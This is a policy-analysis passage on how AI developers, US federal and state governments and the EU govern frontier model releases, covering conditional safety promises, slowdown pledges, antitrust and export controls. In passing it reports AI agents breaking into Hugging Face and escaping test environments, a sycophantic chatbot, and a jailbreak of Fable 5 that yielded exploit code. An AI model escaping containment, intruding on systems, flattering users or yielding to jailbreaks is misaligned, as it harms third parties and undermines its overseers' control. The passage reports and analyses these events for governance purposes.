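In practice, the profit motive and honest error are hard to separate, because people find it easier to believe that a profitable product is safe. If commercial hopes raise each of the five developers' estimates by 0.5, the chance that at least one wrongly releases the capability rises from 58% to 84%. The chance that a majority wrongly votes for release rises from 3% to 17%. Voting protects the public less when all the voters have the same financial interest.

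### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks now account for competitors that take fewer precautions. Under the 2025 framework described earlier, OpenAI may reduce its safeguards in response to a rival if it stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also rigorously confirm the rival's conduct and share information showing that its own safeguards are still stronger.

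The exception is broader than OpenAI's summary of the change suggests. The summary refers to a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, but under the framework a rival only has to develop one. OpenAI's internal advisory group also considers the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce these routine judgements, so a rival's conduct could influence a release without outsiders knowing.

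Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. Its condition that OpenAI's safeguards stay stronger than the rival's is a low bar, because a company could weaken its safeguards a great deal and still be better than the most careless developer. The condition about overall risk is stricter, but if OpenAI measures the increase from a baseline that the rival has already raised, each increase can look small while the total risk keeps growing, as in other comparisons with a moving baseline.

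Anthropic has gone further in making its promises conditional. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. PC Gamer quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explaining that he did not think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

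Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still has some unconditional commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, for example, that Anthropic will keep at least its existing level of protection for models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Other promises depend on competitors:

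| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a significant lead | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has the lead |
| All competitors at the same level have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay until it can |
| One competitor has a much better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

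Anthropic's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic has not promised to delay if a careless competitor is close behind, although this is the kind of race that people worry about most. The company says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it has not committed to pausing in those situations.

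There are good reasons for conditional promises. A company that stops alone may lose the money and influence it needs for safety research, while less careful companies determine how fast the field moves. A promise that everyone expects the company to break under pressure is worth little, and stating the limits in advance is more honest. Conditional promises can also encourage cooperation. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors gives those competitors some assurance that they will not lose business by being careful.

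If one developer uses an exception to weaken its safeguards, a second may cite that as a reason to do the same, and a third may cite both. Companies know little about one another's safeguards, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation applies. Without good information, a company under commercial pressure will tend to believe that its rivals are careless. OpenAI's clause is riskier here because it loosens safeguards when a rival behaves badly, whereas Anthropic's promises mostly tighten them when rivals behave well.

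A company could reduce the danger by keeping a minimum standard whatever its rivals do and making only stricter measures depend on their behavior. It could also have an outside assessor check the claim about a rival before relaxing any measure. Companies can show restraint despite competition, as OpenAI did when it delayed GPT-6 Astra and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while its rivals carried on.

### Four attempts at a common norm

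Developers have also tried to adopt common rules. In June 2022 three makers of language models, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published joint principles for deploying them. The companies recommended that developers prohibit misuse and enforce the ban, test models and document their weaknesses, and share what they learn about safety and misuse. OpenAI has done much of this, for example by publishing reports on people who misuse its products. But the principles had no deadlines or measures and did not specify when a developer should withhold a model.

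The Partnership on AI published more detailed guidance in October 2023. It recommended different precautions for different kinds of model and release, with the most for powerful models and open access. For frontier models, which it defined as those that significantly advance the state of the art, it advised developers to begin with restricted access and a staged release. Companies helped to write the guidance, but nobody had to sign it. A developer slightly behind the leaders could also publish a model's weights without going against the advice on frontier models, even if the model was as dangerous as the best ones of a few months earlier.

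Companies made their most specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed them at first, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.AI. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of severe risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

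The signatories did better at publishing frameworks than at specifying when they would stop. About a dozen companies had published a framework by the Paris summit or soon after, including several that had none before Seoul. Others, such as Mistral, missed the deadline. Stelling and colleagues found that the frameworks did a poor job of defining how much risk a company would accept, so outsiders could seldom tell when the promise to stop would apply. Anthropic's 2026 policy is also hard to reconcile with the spirit of that promise, because the company no longer commits to pause regardless of what its competitors do. The policy may still comply with the wording, since each signatory sets its own limit.

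The Frontier Model Forum is a permanent body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. Its members exchange safety research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This helps prevent honest mistakes, because a company that knows what its rivals have found is less likely to be alone in underestimating a risk. But the Forum does not decide whether its members may release a model.

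None of these arrangements includes penalties for companies that break their promises or inspections to check that they keep them. They also leave out important developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot, which publish some of the strongest open-weight models, did not sign the Seoul commitments. The commitments still had some value, because journalists and researchers could see which companies had published a framework and compare the frameworks. Companies are much easier to embarrass into publishing a document by a set date than into following a general principle.

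### Pacing the Frontier

In the summer of 2026, people inside the AI companies asked for stronger measures. On June 4, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. According to Axios, it was the first leading developer to do so. On July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier".

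The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* counted 1,134 signatures on the statement at its launch, and the total soon passed 1,200. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a count in which about 10% of employees had signed at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI, and 2% at Google and its DeepMind laboratory, but those who signed include many of the most senior researchers.

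The statement warns that AI may soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people can understand or control. It calls on the American government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing that work. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once, with some way to verify that everyone has slowed down. This addresses the prisoner's dilemma, since the companies can't trust one another's promises without verification.

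Critics objected to the statement for different reasons. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the signatories' employers, "They could just stop." Others suspected that the largest companies wanted rules to keep out smaller ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement was too mild. He argued that engineers would close a bridge immediately if experts disagreed about its safety as much as they do about AI's.

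Catalini's question is the hardest to answer. Some experts propose an arrangement like nuclear arms control, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other's inspectors onto missile sites under a 1987 agreement. But inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure progress in software. In his objection, Sinofsky ignores what a company would lose by stopping alone, though he is right that companies could do more without an agreement. Mowshowitz, who supports the statement, thinks each company would benefit from moving resources into safety work even if no competitor did.

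The proposals became more ambitious on September 12, when Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to slow its improvement of the most advanced models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within nine hours the four biggest AI developers had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, as did Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI had been conspicuously absent from the July statement. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction but said the details still had to be worked out. Amodei himself doubted that the strongest forms of global agreement were likely, and thought democracies could slow down only to the extent that they kept their lead over China.

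The leaders had agreed that progress should be slower, but they had not announced how slow, who would measure it, or what would happen to a company that went faster. They also expressed their support quickly and in public, which is much easier than delaying a profitable model.

### Zuckerberg's case for separate decisions

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to join them, although Meta's chief scientist had signed the July statement. He argued that each company should make its own technology safe. He expected customer demand and legal liability to keep companies careful, saying that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes his view as close to that of Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia,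 who has said AI companies should "run as fast as they can".

The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reported that Zuckerberg thought a company could pause over safety concerns. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months but Rejects Calls* (2026) reported that Meta had held back its own Muse model for months.

His argument works best for faults that customers notice and dislike. A business will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files. But many users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, at least at first, and the women in the sexualised images Grok made had no say in whether other people used it. Liability can help such victims only if they can identify the company responsible and prove the damage. Nobody can easily sue over a general loss of trust in recordings, so neither customers nor courts give a company much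 reason to prevent it.

### What antitrust law allows

An agreement to slow down may also be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If carmakers agreed to stop improving their engines, customers would get worse cars for the same money, and the same reasoning could apply to AI models.

On September 18, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, alleging that an agreement to slow down AI violated the Sherman Act. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). Amodei had written that companies would need a "narrow waiver" from the government for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and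 a colleague then confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. They are seeking triple damages and an end to the alleged agreement.

These are allegations, and the companies could argue that general support for a slower pace is not an agreement to limit anything in particular. But good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is harmful.

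The plaintiffs accept a company's right to slow down by itself, according to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). They also accept requests for regulation or for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sharing information about a security flaw is probably much safer legally than agreeing on launch dates or on how fast models may improve, because it does not limit what customers can buy.

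Antitrust law makes some remedies for the unilateralist's curse risky for companies. A binding vote among competitors on whether one of them may release a product looks a lot like the kind of agreement the law forbids. But a company can estimate for itself how such a vote would turn out and raise its own standard for release, since neither step requires an agreement.

A legal exemption would make joint limits safer for the companies. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and that the administration dismissed the request as the companies' attempt to protect themselves from competition. The suspicion is reasonable, because the same agreement could both prevent a disaster and keep prices high. An exemption would be easier to defend if it covered only specified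 safety measures, expired on a fixed date, and let an outside body attend the discussions and publish what the companies agreed.

Without an exemption, a cautious company can still lawfully influence others. The voice-cloning company could require every customer to prove that a voice is theirs, publish its fraud rate, and ask the government to impose the same requirement on its competitors. It would lose some customers to less careful companies in the meantime, but banks and journalists could compare its record with their records.

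## Government review and legal duties before release

A government can impose the same release conditions on every developer, while competitors may not be allowed to agree on those conditions among themselves. China makes companies pass a security assessment and register before they launch a public generative AI service that could influence opinion. Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring developers to get permission before a release. Developers there still have some legal duties, and in 2026 the American government pressed them to accept conditions that no AI law imposed.

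| Rule | Legal force in December 2026 | What a developer does before release |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Gives the American government early access to its most capable models |
| American export controls | Binding once the Commerce Department applies them to a model | Keeps foreign nationals from using the model, or gets a licence |
| California's SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Publishes a safety framework, follows it, and reports on each new model |
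| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Much the same as in California |
| EU AI Act | Binding on general-purpose models since August 2025 | Documents the model and, if it is very capable, assesses and reduces its risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act | Sends regulators a safety framework and a report on the model |

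### Executive Order 14409

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) tells federal agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview.

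The order also set up a voluntary framework. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered, let the government examine it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will get it early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to those partners. The public may wait much longer than 30 days if the partners get a head start, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before the public release.

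The order states that nothing in this part authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model.

Officials finished the framework around August 1 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product, which makes the tests more relevant but leaves less time to fix any problems they find.

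The framework excludes open-weight models. If the aim is to prevent permanent mistakes, these are the models it most needs to cover, because nobody can undo their release. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials were considering extending the framework to them.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, ten days after signing the order, the administration used a stronger tool, an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban included some of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

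Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that less capable models could find the same flaws. Every model the company tested, including its small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration. Anthropic was arguing, in effect, that the jailbreak added no risk. It ran these tests itself, but the result is specific enough for others to check, and the government published no evidence to the contrary.

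The government may still have had good reason to act before it knew how far the jailbreak extended. A temporary suspension of a hosted model is reversible, and waiting could have allowed serious harm if the method had given users access to the model's most dangerous abilities. Keeping Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks over a narrow flaw is harder to justify. Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

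Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for these and future models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). He could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments.

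Anthropic has since proposed a scale for deciding which jailbreaks are serious, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It scores jailbreaks on how far they take someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they allow, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily others could find the method. A shared scale would give officials a public reason to act or not. The Amazon finding would presumably have scored low on the first measure.

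### The delay of GPT-5.6

The government asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month and thought it might have to release it in stages. It did not expect officials to approve each customer and limit the launch to around 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The limited preview began on June 26.

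OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company agreed because it saw this as the best route to a broad release within weeks. The company objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users and from people defending computer systems. OpenAI had judged that the model did not cross the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, then ran further tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

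### Whether this amounts to licensing

A White House official denied that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios (July 2026), adding that companies alone decide the timing and scope of a release. The order's disclaimer supports this position, and OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary.

Critics on the left and the right think the practice contradicts the disclaimer. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order really created an involuntary system of preapproval. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, accepts that no single step was a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic, so it could hardly treat a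 request from the same government as optional.

Officials' statements support the critics' case. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick as writing that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that when he withdrew the controls, he announced that "a license is no longer required" to export the models. So for eighteen days, Anthropic legally needed a licence to serve foreign users, and in practice it could not serve Americans without one either.

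For the leading closed developers, the critics are right that the review works like a licensing system. But an ordinary licensing system would give applicants a published standard, a deadline for the decision, written reasons and a right of appeal, and this one does not. Without these protections, the Center for American Progress warns, a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give one political party early access to a new model before an election. It presents these abuses as hypothetical, but notes that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a military contract. It also concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate.

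The secrecy makes such suspicions hard to test. A White House official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). There is a case for withholding details of the classified tests, which hackers could exploit, but it is hard to see how they could exploit a list of companies' procedural duties. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Conner asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). That matters because Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards.

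On September 1, the non-profit Protect Democracy sued four federal offices to obtain the framework and an explanation of its legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release the framework.

Others object that the government has done too little. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* that the order laid the groundwork for a workable system but failed to make it mandatory. Anthropic takes a similar view despite its experience, and wants a law that gives the government power to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process. Smaller and open-source laboratories fear that rules discussed with a few dominant firms will entrench those firms' closed models, according to Fortune (2026).

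### What the states require

California and New York do not review models before release. Their laws make large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations; most duties apply only if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same size limits |
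| What they publish | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required, but the report must disclose any use of outside assessors | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

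The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315.

California's law also covers models that the public can't use. As Charnock and colleagues explain, developers must assess the catastrophic risks of internal use and send the state a summary every quarter. But the law doesn't specify what the summary should include about those models, so a company can comply and still disclose little.

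The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to the full law, and a much smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. A company publicly found to have broken its own safety rules might lose more money from customers leaving than from the fine.

### How a published promise becomes law

SB 53 makes a voluntary policy enforceable. The developer writes its own framework, the law requires the developer to publish and follow it, and California's attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer does not.

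The Midas Project, an AI watchdog, tested this idea in February 2026, a month after the law took effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first rated High for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that the company had released it without them.

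OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its framework's wording ambiguous and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and staff judgement.

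The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already ranked first in public tests of independent work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the wording was clear. The attorney general's office would not confirm whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's reading may be right, but the company should have settled the question before the release. An unclear promise does very little to restrain a developer that can wait until it announces the product to interpret the promise.

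The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because it penalises a developer that breaks a strict commitment but not one that wrote only that it "may consider" a pause. A company can legally weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor, since companies choose their own plan and need only follow it and be honest about it. A minimum standard for the plan itself would fix this, but legislators would then have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

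### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the company endangered the public by building AI without safeguards, and that the break-in was a foreseeable result. The case is at an early stage, and OpenAI may be able to show that its precautions were reasonable when it took them.

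The suit matters for release decisions because the agents ran mainly on an internal research model. If the state wins, developers will have to consider their liability for testing a model as well as for releasing it.

A standard based on foreseeability may discourage companies from documenting the dangers they imagine, because thorough records could make it easier to prove later that a company foresaw one of them. Courts could avoid this by also treating honest forecasts as evidence of care, provided that the company acted on them.

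### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers any company that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Providers must keep technical documentation, give other companies the information they need to build on the model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Some of these duties don't apply to open models.

The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by attacking its safeguards), assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if the model's weights are open.

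The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to explain how companies can meet these obligations. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that they do. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models by the time they release it. The report must also cover how the company has used the model to develop or oversee other models. In many cases, signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model.

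The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. But since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict them on the European market or withdraw them from it, and fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

It is unclear how far these powers apply to a model that a company is still testing. In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, after both had disclosed that agents had got out of test environments. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

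The Act's text supports both sides. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which doesn't describe an accidental escape well. However, the duty to reduce systemic risk explicitly includes risks that arise from a model's development, which would mean little if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's case will probably be stronger for a model that the company later sold in Europe than for one it never released.

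### Which rules reach social harms

Most of these rules concern sudden disasters. The federal order covers only hacking. California defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The definition includes only certain causes, such as help with weapons, autonomous crime or a model escaping its developer's control. Emotional dependence on a chatbot would not qualify, because it is not a single incident and has none of those causes.

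The EU's definition is much broader. Systemic risks include foreseeable harm to public health, fundamental rights or "society as a whole", if the harm can spread widely. The Code lists four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for others. A regulator could therefore ask whether a developer had considered dependence or a general loss of trust in recordings. But the company makes the first judgement, and the law still requires the harm to be foreseeable.

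Narrower laws deal with particular social harms. Since January 2026, California's SB 243 has required operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be children that they are talking to a machine, at least every three hours. The law helps with a well-known danger, but a legislature can't write such a law for a harm that nobody has noticed yet.

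The voice-cloning company would probably be too small for the state laws on frontier models, and its specialised tool might not count as a general-purpose model under the EU's AI Act. It would still have to obey fraud and privacy laws, and the Act would require it to mark its recordings as artificial in a form that software can detect. It would not have to estimate in advance how many voice actors might lose work.

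### Bills before Congress

American lawmakers have proposed turning some of the voluntary practice into law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and would fine those that released a model without doing so at least $1 million a day. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at a framework. It wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary, with public disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

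In June OpenAI suggested writing the rules of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then overriding the states, while giving CAISI a larger role in testing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines this plan, which OpenAI called "reverse federalism". Anthropic circulated a draft bill under which the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web reported in October that safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's standard would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the government could never use it to block a model because of slow social harm.

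The strongest disagreement is over state AI laws. The administration wants Congress to replace them with a single, lighter national policy, and a December 2025 executive order told the attorney general to challenge them in court, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). Companies fairly complain that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow, especially for smaller developers.

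In September, the sponsors of the three state laws called on the laboratories to negotiate a common pace of development that outsiders could verify (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They said that this should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond.

A national law could set a common minimum and still let states add rules for harms that appear later. California could not have written its chatbot law in 2019, when few people foresaw the harms it addresses. If Congress bars states from acting on the next unforeseen harm, the country will have to wait for Congress to agree on a remedy.
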